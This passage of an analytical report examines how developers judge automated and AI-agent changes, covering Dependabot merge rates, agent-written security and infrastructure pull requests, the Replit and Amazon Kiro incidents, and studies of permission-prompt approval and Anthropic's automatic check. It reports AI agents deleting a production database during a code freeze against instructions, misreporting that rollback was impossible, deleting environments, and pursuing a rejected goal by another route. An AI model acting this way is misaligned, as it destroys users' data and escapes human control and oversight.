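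Later studies found different rates. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022) found that developers merged 74–76% of security updates, depending on how they had set up Dependabot. In *Securing Dependencies*, Mohayeji, Agaronian and colleagues found that developers merged 57% of 4,195 updates in 978 JavaScript projects. They suggest that their figure is lower than the early study's because the older version of Dependabot could merge its own updates, and because GitHub later switched the bot on for projects that had not asked for it. Some of the acceptances in the early study may therefore have involved no human decision.

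Many projects also seem to have a general policy of accepting or ignoring the bot's updates. In the study by Mohayeji and colleagues, at least a quarter of projects merged none of their updates and at least a quarter merged all of them, although many projects received only one or two.

In the survey for *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice*, about 85% of developers agreed that they merge an update quickly if the tests pass and otherwise do the update by hand. One wrote, "I almost never have to look at Dependabot PRs because I have tests". This is sensible if the tests are good, because they provide evidence that doesn't come from the bot. It would work less well for cloud permissions, because tests may reveal that an application has too little access but usually won't reveal that it has far too much.

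Dependabot can display a compatibility score, the share of other projects whose tests passed after the same update. Developers merged 80% of updates with a perfect score and 30% of those with a score below 80%. However, they may have been responding to failures in their own tests rather than to the score, and only 3.4% of the pull requests had a score.

Mohayeji and colleagues searched for merged updates that developers had later reversed and found none. This is encouraging, but some updates may still have broken something, since developers could have repaired their own code instead of reversing the update. Some developers also worried about breakage before merging. Among 213 cases where developers explained their response, 59 involved compatibility, and in 40 of those the developers said the update would break something. The largest group, 68 cases, concerned how the project was run. For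 example, some projects used GitHub only to display a copy of code managed elsewhere.

Nearly a third of the vulnerabilities were gone within a day of Dependabot's proposal, but about 18% remained for more than a year. Half of the bot's successful fixes were merged within a day, while half of the manual fixes took at least six weeks. Mohayeji and colleagues conclude that rejecting the bot's updates leaves projects exposed for longer. That is probably true in some cases, but developers may also merge the easy updates and make the difficult ones manually. Manual fixes were somewhat more likely to involve a new major version of a package (6.8% against 4.7%), and such versions often require changes to the program.

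Some developers tried to reduce the number of proposals. When projects changed their limit on open Dependabot pull requests more than 90 days after adopting the bot, they lowered it 62.5% of the time. To prevent future alerts, developers in 11 of the cases that Mohayeji and colleagues examined had deleted the files listing their exact package versions. The vulnerable packages may have stayed in use, just as attacks can continue unseen after someone adds an exclusion to a noisy detection rule.

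### Security fixes from AI agents

Dependabot mostly changes version numbers, but a coding agent can rewrite the program itself. Agents now do a noticeable amount of security patching. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) identified 469 published security advisories whose fixes came from projects with public signs of agent use, and 431 of those advisories dated from the first nine months of 2026. The paper found direct evidence that an agent had contributed in 448 of the 469 cases.

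In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) examined the outcomes of 675 security-related pull requests that five coding agents created before August 2025. Developers merged 354, closed 219 without merging and left 102 open. Excluding the open ones, the acceptance rate was 62%.

Rabbi and colleagues also ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known kinds of weakness, on each project before and after the proposed change. It found at least one new weakness in 104 of the 675 pull requests (15%). Their results by agent make it possible to compare this with the developers' decisions:

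| | Merged | Closed without merging | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep found a new weakness | 51 | 29 | 36% |
| Semgrep found no new weakness | 303 | 190 | 39% |

If Semgrep's findings were the ground truth, the catch rate would be 36% and the wrongful rejection rate 39%, so developers would have separated bad pull requests from good ones about as well as random chance.

The developers should not be judged too harshly, because Semgrep raises false alarms and misses real flaws. Its most common finding was an inefficient text-search pattern, which is often a minor problem. Many closures also had little to do with code quality. Developers gave no reason for 39% of them, and another 12% followed inactivity. Still, it is worrying that pull requests with new weaknesses were no less likely to be merged, especially since they were meant to improve security.

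More review time may not solve this. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied a different filter to the same collection of pull requests and identified 1,293 as security-related. Developers took longer to deal with these than with the agents' other pull requests, and merged them less often. Siddiq and colleagues interpret this as greater scrutiny, but a long delay could also mean that nobody was looking at the pull request.

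Agents can also undo some of the benefit of automated fixes by choosing vulnerable packages. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) found that agents' pull requests removed 826 known vulnerabilities by changing packages but introduced 924. Most of these agents were probably working on other tasks, so the net increase of 98 doesn't show that they fail when asked to fix a vulnerability. It does suggest that one tool could add vulnerable packages to a project while another removes them.

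### Changes to infrastructure code

Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) collected 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026 for *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, the largest study of proposed changes to cloud infrastructure. They separated agents that openly signed their pull requests from "silent" agents, whose work developers mostly submitted under their own names, but which left traces in individual edits.

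| Who wrote the change | Pull requests | Merged | Difference from people in the same project |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (no trace of an agent) | 199,343 | 78.9% | n/a |
| Silent agents | 27,842 | 87.4% | −4.0 points |
| Openly identified agents | 10,779 | 76.3% | −10.4 points |
| Conventional bots | 111,192 | 51.8% | −29.9 points |

The last column also adjusts for the size of the change, the tool and the month. Silent agents have the highest merge rate overall but a slightly lower one than people within the same project. This can happen because developers mostly use these agents in projects that merge nearly everything. The bots' low rate is also misleading, because newer changes had replaced about 70% of their unmerged ones.

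Developers merge a smaller share of changes when the agent submits them openly than when a person submits them under their own name. For GitHub's Copilot, they merged 70% of the changes the agent submitted itself and 87% of those a person submitted. The gap isn't necessarily due to prejudice against AI, because a person who submits an agent's work has probably looked at it and may have discarded the worst attempts before opening a pull request. The overall merge rate leaves out those discarded attempts.

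Barrak and colleagues estimate that maintainers clearly rejected only about 3% of unmerged changes from silent agents and 6% of those from openly identified agents. More than half of the unmerged changes in both groups had no recorded reason. As with Dependabot, the share of changes left unmerged is therefore a poor estimate of how often people think the advice is wrong.

Some of these changes carry obvious risks. About 14% of silent agents' changes and 10% of people's broadened permissions, although the difference could be due to chance. The share was 24% when agents added resources to an existing system. About a quarter of agents' migrations and removals might have destroyed stored data, but this estimate is tentative. Within the same project, developers merged silent agents' permission-broadening changes only 1.6 percentage points less often than people's, and this difference could also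 be due to chance.

The study doesn't record whether merged changes caused outages or security problems. In its closest check on quality, a comparison of 2,645 pairs of changes, agents and people introduced wasteful or badly organised set-ups equally often, in about 10% of changes.

A merge also doesn't prove that a second person examined the change. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, studied merged pull requests from June and July 2025 in which agents had changed both a program and the files used to build or run it. In their two matched samples, 43% and 56% of these pull requests had no comment or review from anyone but the author, compared with 19% for comparable changes by people.

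The gap remained among outside contributors who had no right to change the project directly, so it can't be fully explained by trusted developers using agents on their own projects without needing approval. Others reviewed 83% of the pull requests that these contributors wrote themselves and 64% of those from agents. The developer running the agent may have read the code carefully without leaving a trace in the data. Most of the combined changes in the study affected automated testing and release, and fewer than 10% touched the templates that define cloud resources, so the figures may not hold for permissions or storage.

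### Suggestions during an outage

*Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 could help on-call engineers quickly find the cause of a cloud failure and restore the service. Using more than 40,000 incidents at Microsoft, the researchers scored the suggested causes and remedies for similarity in wording and meaning, and asked the people who were responsible for handling the incidents to evaluate the suggestions. They concluded that the approach was effective and had potential. However, the models are now very old.

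A year later, *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024) gave a newer model examples in its prompt to avoid the expense of retraining it on incident data. The paper warns that the model can invent facts, which could send an engineer to the wrong system while the service stays down.

Similarity scores and engineers' ratings don't measure how often engineers apply the advice or whether it is correct. Suppose an online shop slows down after a software release, and a model suggests restarting the database. The engineer checks the database's logs first and finds that the new release is sending the database too many requests. The engineer might rate the suggestion as useful because it led to the logs, even though the remedy was wrong and the engineer didn't apply it.

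If the engineer had restarted the database instead, the shop might have recovered for only an hour. The incident record could still list the restart as a successful fix, and a later model that suggested a restart would score well for similarity to the recorded fix. To measure correctness, someone would have to establish the cause independently, after the pressure to restore the service has passed.

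### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a service whose AI agent builds applications from written instructions. The agent deleted his live production database during a code freeze, when no changes were allowed. Lemkin had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025).

Lemkin apparently had no proposal to accept or reject. The approval step existed only as an instruction to the agent, which still had access to delete the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. According to Fortune (2025), Replit's new safeguards included automatically separating development and production databases and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separate databases would have limited the damage even if the agent had ignored every instruction.

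The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the database by rolling it back to an earlier version. Lemkin repeated this on X, but later wrote that "the rollback did work", in a post that LatestLY reproduces. Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually, while NDTV reports Masad's statement that Replit's backups allow a one-click restore. These accounts may describe the same recovery in different words. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer, he might have given up on data that he could still recover.

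Many news reports quoted the agent's explanation of its mistake, including the statement in Tom's Hardware that it had "panicked instead of thinking". The explanation is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can write a plausible account of a mistake whether or not it matches the real cause.

### Amazon's Kiro

The second case is more disputed. In mid-December 2025, an AWS tool that shows customers their cloud costs stopped working in one region in mainland China. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Amazon's Kiro coding agent make changes. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

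Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

Both accounts could be true. A role with too much access made the deletion possible, and the agent may have chosen a drastic fix that most engineers would have avoided. Neither account makes clear whether Kiro asked before deleting the environment. The engineer may have approved that specific action, approved a vaguer plan, or set up the agent so that it didn't need to ask. An AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the AI resolve the problem "without intervention", which best fits the last possibility.

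Employees said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which seems a sensible response to either version of events.

The accounts also conflict over a second incident. Employees told the Financial Times that another Amazon AI tool, Q Developer, had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon first told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its public rebuttal the next day, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the other incident affected something outside AWS, but Amazon did not explain. Reuters summarised the Financial Times report as describing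 two outages in December, but the original had placed them in "recent months".

Automation that doesn't involve an AI agent can cause far greater damage. A 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 took many companies' websites and apps offline, including ChatGPT. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

### Why incidents give no error rate

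These incidents, like the dismissed alerts at Target and 3CX, can't be used to calculate an error rate, because neither Replit nor Amazon has published how many similar changes succeeded. The number of failures is also uncertain, because an agent's mistake is much less likely to reach the press if someone fixes it within minutes.

Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To support this, it would need to compare how often similar changes to production systems caused an interruption when made with and without an agent. A raw comparison could mislead in either direction, since engineers may give agents mostly routine work, or may turn to them for problems that others have failed to solve.

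## Approval of permission prompts from coding agents

An approval prompt is supposed to prevent deletions like the one blamed on Kiro, but it helps only if the person reading it recognises the danger and rejects the action.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains when Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, stops to ask the user for permission. In manual mode, it asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. A shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system, and it can do almost anything the user's account can do. A prompt to list the files in a folder may look much like a prompt to give an account administrator rights.

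Most people who answer these prompts are not security staff. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 coding agent users for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of these, 53% were software developers or engineers, and 38% worked on production systems. They approve commands, deletions and access changes one at a time, usually in the middle of another task.

### Approval rates in everyday use

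Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. The company doesn't explain why rejections fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions. The mix of people still answering prompts may also have changed, because Anthropic introduced an automatic alternative in March.

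Anthropic argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users approve prompts without reading them, although it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If so, the rate mostly reflects how users treat safe commands and is weak evidence of how carefully they read prompts.

Users reject far more of the agent's plans, about 39%. A plan describes the work ahead, and the user reviews it before the agent starts. Users may reject a plan because they want a different design, not because it is dangerous. They also have more reason to read a plan than another routine request to run a test, because the plan sets the direction of the whole task.

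The 97% also excludes actions that needed no approval. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off.

### What 1,053 testers did with a dangerous command

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

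Anthropic put the same commands to its automatic check, a second language model that replaces most prompts in what the company calls auto mode. The check blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. The agent then usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. The published totals are enough to reconstruct how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

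| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automatic check caught 89%. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the check would still have let 11% through.

With so many testers, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. A larger uncertainty is whether they behaved like developers at work. They had no code or data of their own to lose, and they may have assumed, correctly, that the vendor's test environment was harmless. Developers may read more carefully when a command could delete their own work. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the commands were meant to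 be obviously dangerous.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers rejected ordinary prompts, so their wrongful rejection rate is unknown. The automatic check is unlikely to have done well by blocking nearly everything, since Anthropic reported in March that the check had blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether one tester in seven read every prompt or all of them read about one prompt in seven. In the first case, a company could respond by having its careful readers handle approvals, but that wouldn't help in the second.

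Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the alert fatigue described in security operations centers, but some of the decline may have another cause. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers saw the command at each stage or whether its position was random, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue within a session can't be the main problem, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the beginning.

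Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It sells the automatic mode, used the experiment to justify making it the default, and advertises that teams using it produce about 25% more pull requests. It also chose which dangerous commands to include. If these closely resembled the actions it had designed the check to block, the comparison would favour the check. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that a somewhat fairer choice of commands would probably not reverse the result.

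Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manual sessions and 2.4% of the automatic ones. But users had chosen their own mode, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the system flagged automatic sessions three times as often as manual ones, such harm would be slightly more common per session in automatic mode.

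### Should people still review infrastructure changes?

Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its experiment gives little support to this advice if "review" means answering ordinary prompts. Testers rejected six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check allowed. Using both safeguards would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the automatic check alone, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

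The March account contains a better argument for human review. Anthropic tested the automatic check on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the check missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

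The person who gave the instruction has information that the check lacks, because they know what they meant. If an engineer asks an agent to cancel "my job" and the agent selects a colleague's job with a similar name, the engineer can see the mistake immediately if they read the permission request. The experiment probably didn't test this advantage, because its planted commands were dangerous regardless of what the tester had asked for.

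These 52 cases can't show how often people would catch such mistakes, though. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

High stakes don't reliably make people read permission prompts more carefully. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers working on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving six of seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. The data are self-reported, and heavier use of agents might explain part of the difference. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that developers will start reading prompts carefully just because a command affects production.

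Anthropic's advice is therefore reasonable if the review is a separate step with few decisions and a reviewer who knows the system. The experiment did not test that kind of review. Its setup was much closer to switching back to manual prompts for a deployment.

The automatic check can also catch mistakes in permission changes. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and the check blocked it. Anthropic chose this example, so it doesn't show how often the check catches such mistakes.

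### Prompts that explain the consequences

People might catch more unauthorized actions if permission prompts included more information. Suppose a user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals but no individual invoices, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called "report". The recipient is correct and the filename looks harmless, but the file contains the invoices, and nobody could tell that from the request alone.

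*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers from social media communities. Each volunteer used one kind and made 12 decisions, six about safe requests and six about unsafe ones, for 960 decisions in total.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
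|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Volunteers caught 54 of 120 unsafe requests (45%) with the plainest prompt and 91 of 120 (76%) with the summary. This gain is hard to attribute to chance, even with only 20 people in each group. The wrongful rejection rate also rose, from 8% to 14%, but that is a difference of only seven decisions and could easily be chance.

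Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether the summary helped more than the chronological log, which contained the same facts. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the summary lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point decrease to a 3.8-point increase, so it may have helped considerably or not at all. For violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

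Even a small rise in the rate of wrongful rejections matters when most requests are safe. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, 100 of them unsafe, and people behave as they did in the experiment. Replacing the plain prompt with the summary would stop about 31 more unsafe actions, but people would also reject about 580 more safe ones. They would spend roughly 47 more hours reading, if the median times are typical. This might be worthwhile for changes to a production database but not for edits to a test file.

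The volunteers also saw only correct summaries. In practice, software has to work out the consequences, and if it misses one, the summary will be falsely reassuring. In a separate test by Hossain and colleagues, such software detected 89% of violations. When they let it block actions without asking anyone, two small language models carried out unsafe actions in 6 and 7 of 120 runs, down from 52 and 58. Each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. If software can describe a harmful consequence accurately, it can often block the action without a prompt.

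### Why the catch rates differ so much

With a plain prompt, the volunteers caught 45% of unsafe requests, while Anthropic's testers caught 14%. A third experiment had a higher rate than either. In that experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Thirty-four of the participants had to approve or reject every action.

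| Experiment | Share of requests that were unsafe or unrequested | Share of those that people rejected | Other requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One request per session | 14% | not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 50% | 45% | 92% |
| Hossain and colleagues, summary | 50% | 76% | 86% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 60% | 94% |

How often people expected a problem may explain part of the gap. Someone who finds a problem in half the requests has good reason to examine the next one, whereas most of Anthropic's testers had probably seen only harmless prompts before the dangerous one. Sawyer and Hancock's participants were likewise worse at detecting malicious emails when such emails were very rare.

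Yan's data suggest that expectation isn't the whole explanation. In another group, an automatic check approved eight harmless actions, so people saw ten prompts, seven of them for unrequested actions. They rejected 54% of those seven, a slightly lower rate than among people who saw all 18 prompts. The difference is small enough to be chance, and nobody told participants which actions were unrequested, so they may not have noticed how common these were. But the data don't show that people were more careful when they saw fewer prompts and a higher share were for unrequested actions.

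The participants also had different tasks. The volunteers and Yan's participants were there to judge requests, while Anthropic's testers were trying to finish coding tasks. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that people monitor automation less closely when another task competes for their attention. Developers normally see these prompts in conditions closer to those of Anthropic's testers, so Anthropic's low figure is more relevant to them despite the artificial setting.

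The requests also differed in how harmful they were. Yan's included a phone call to confirm a flight, which 88% of people allowed, and travel insurance for $12. People who allowed these may have been happy to have them. Excluding the phone call raises the rejection rate from 60% to 68%. Anthropic's commands were supposed to be plainly dangerous, so its testers should have found them easier to reject. Inattention is the most likely explanation for why they rejected so few.

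A proper test would give the same developers the same commands during real work and randomly vary how often a dangerous one appeared.

Yan also had a third group of 35 people decide in advance by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to prompts, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw. Overall, the group stopped only about 40% of unrequested actions. The study can't show why they approved so many, but people who have written rules may feel that the risky cases are already under control.

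### Why practitioners approve

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% of those said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Speed was a common reason for approving prompts without careful review. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which they felt defeated the point of using an agent. Others mentioned deadlines or too many requests. One had worried about permissions at first but stopped after seeing many similar requests. Some interviewees were less careful because they ran the agent in an isolated environment. That reason is more defensible, since isolation limits the damage whether or not they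 read the prompt.

In the survey, 77% of practitioners said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Fifty-six percent said they would never grant an agent full administrator access to their machine. These answers suggest that people try to save their attention for dangerous requests, which would be sensible if they could recognise those requests at a glance.

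In a less reassuring survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type was between 21% and 36%. The types included destructive or privileged commands and changes to infrastructure or production settings. Approving familiar actions quickly can be reasonable, and the researchers didn't ask whether any of these approvals were mistakes.

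Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful with its permission prompts. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers can review code after the agent writes it, but they have to judge a command before seeing what it does. However, developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of what has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands and production changes without close review.

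Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review prompts more closely. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more prompts. Some of these developers may rely on watching the agent and interrupting it, as 57% of all respondents said they did. That can work for a long series of edits, but a deletion may finish before anyone can react.

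Respondents to such surveys are not a random sample, and fraudulent answers are a growing problem. Wu and colleagues kept only 124 of the 492 responses they received through social media and referrals, after removing bots, duplicates and rushed answers.

A refusal usually covers one action, but the developer may have meant to rule out the whole approach. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, the agent stopped asking but carried on with the task, and it was unclear whether it still respected those limits. If an agent reaches the same result another way after a rejection, a catch rate that counts every rejection as a success will be too high.

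### When agents damage files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm. The rest described security demonstrations or weaknesses that had not yet caused known harm.

Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions to run without approval, and in 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information (a few reports involved both). Most of these cases can't be used to measure how well people read prompts, because no prompt was shown. One user switched off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files. The permission remained in place after that task, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Exclusions in detection rules can also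 remain in place after the reason for them has passed.

Zhong and colleagues say users switch off permission prompts because there are so many, sometimes hundreds in a session. That is probably true of many users, although others may just have wanted the agent to work while they were away. If frequent prompts have this effect, adding more could reduce protection even if each one catches something.

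The 31 reports of uninformative prompts involve a different failure, in which even a careful reader can't judge the request. For example, a prompt may name a script without showing what the script will do. Paying closer attention would not have helped these users much, but the extra information provided in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues might have.

Of the 207 reports that described actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved files outside the project the agent was working on. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage was permanent and 29% took substantial effort to repair. The remaining 31% was easy to undo, typically because the project's version history still held the lost files. A developer who approves a bad edit inside a project can often restore the old version from that history, but it doesn't cover personal documents elsewhere on the machine and can't reverse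 a password leak.
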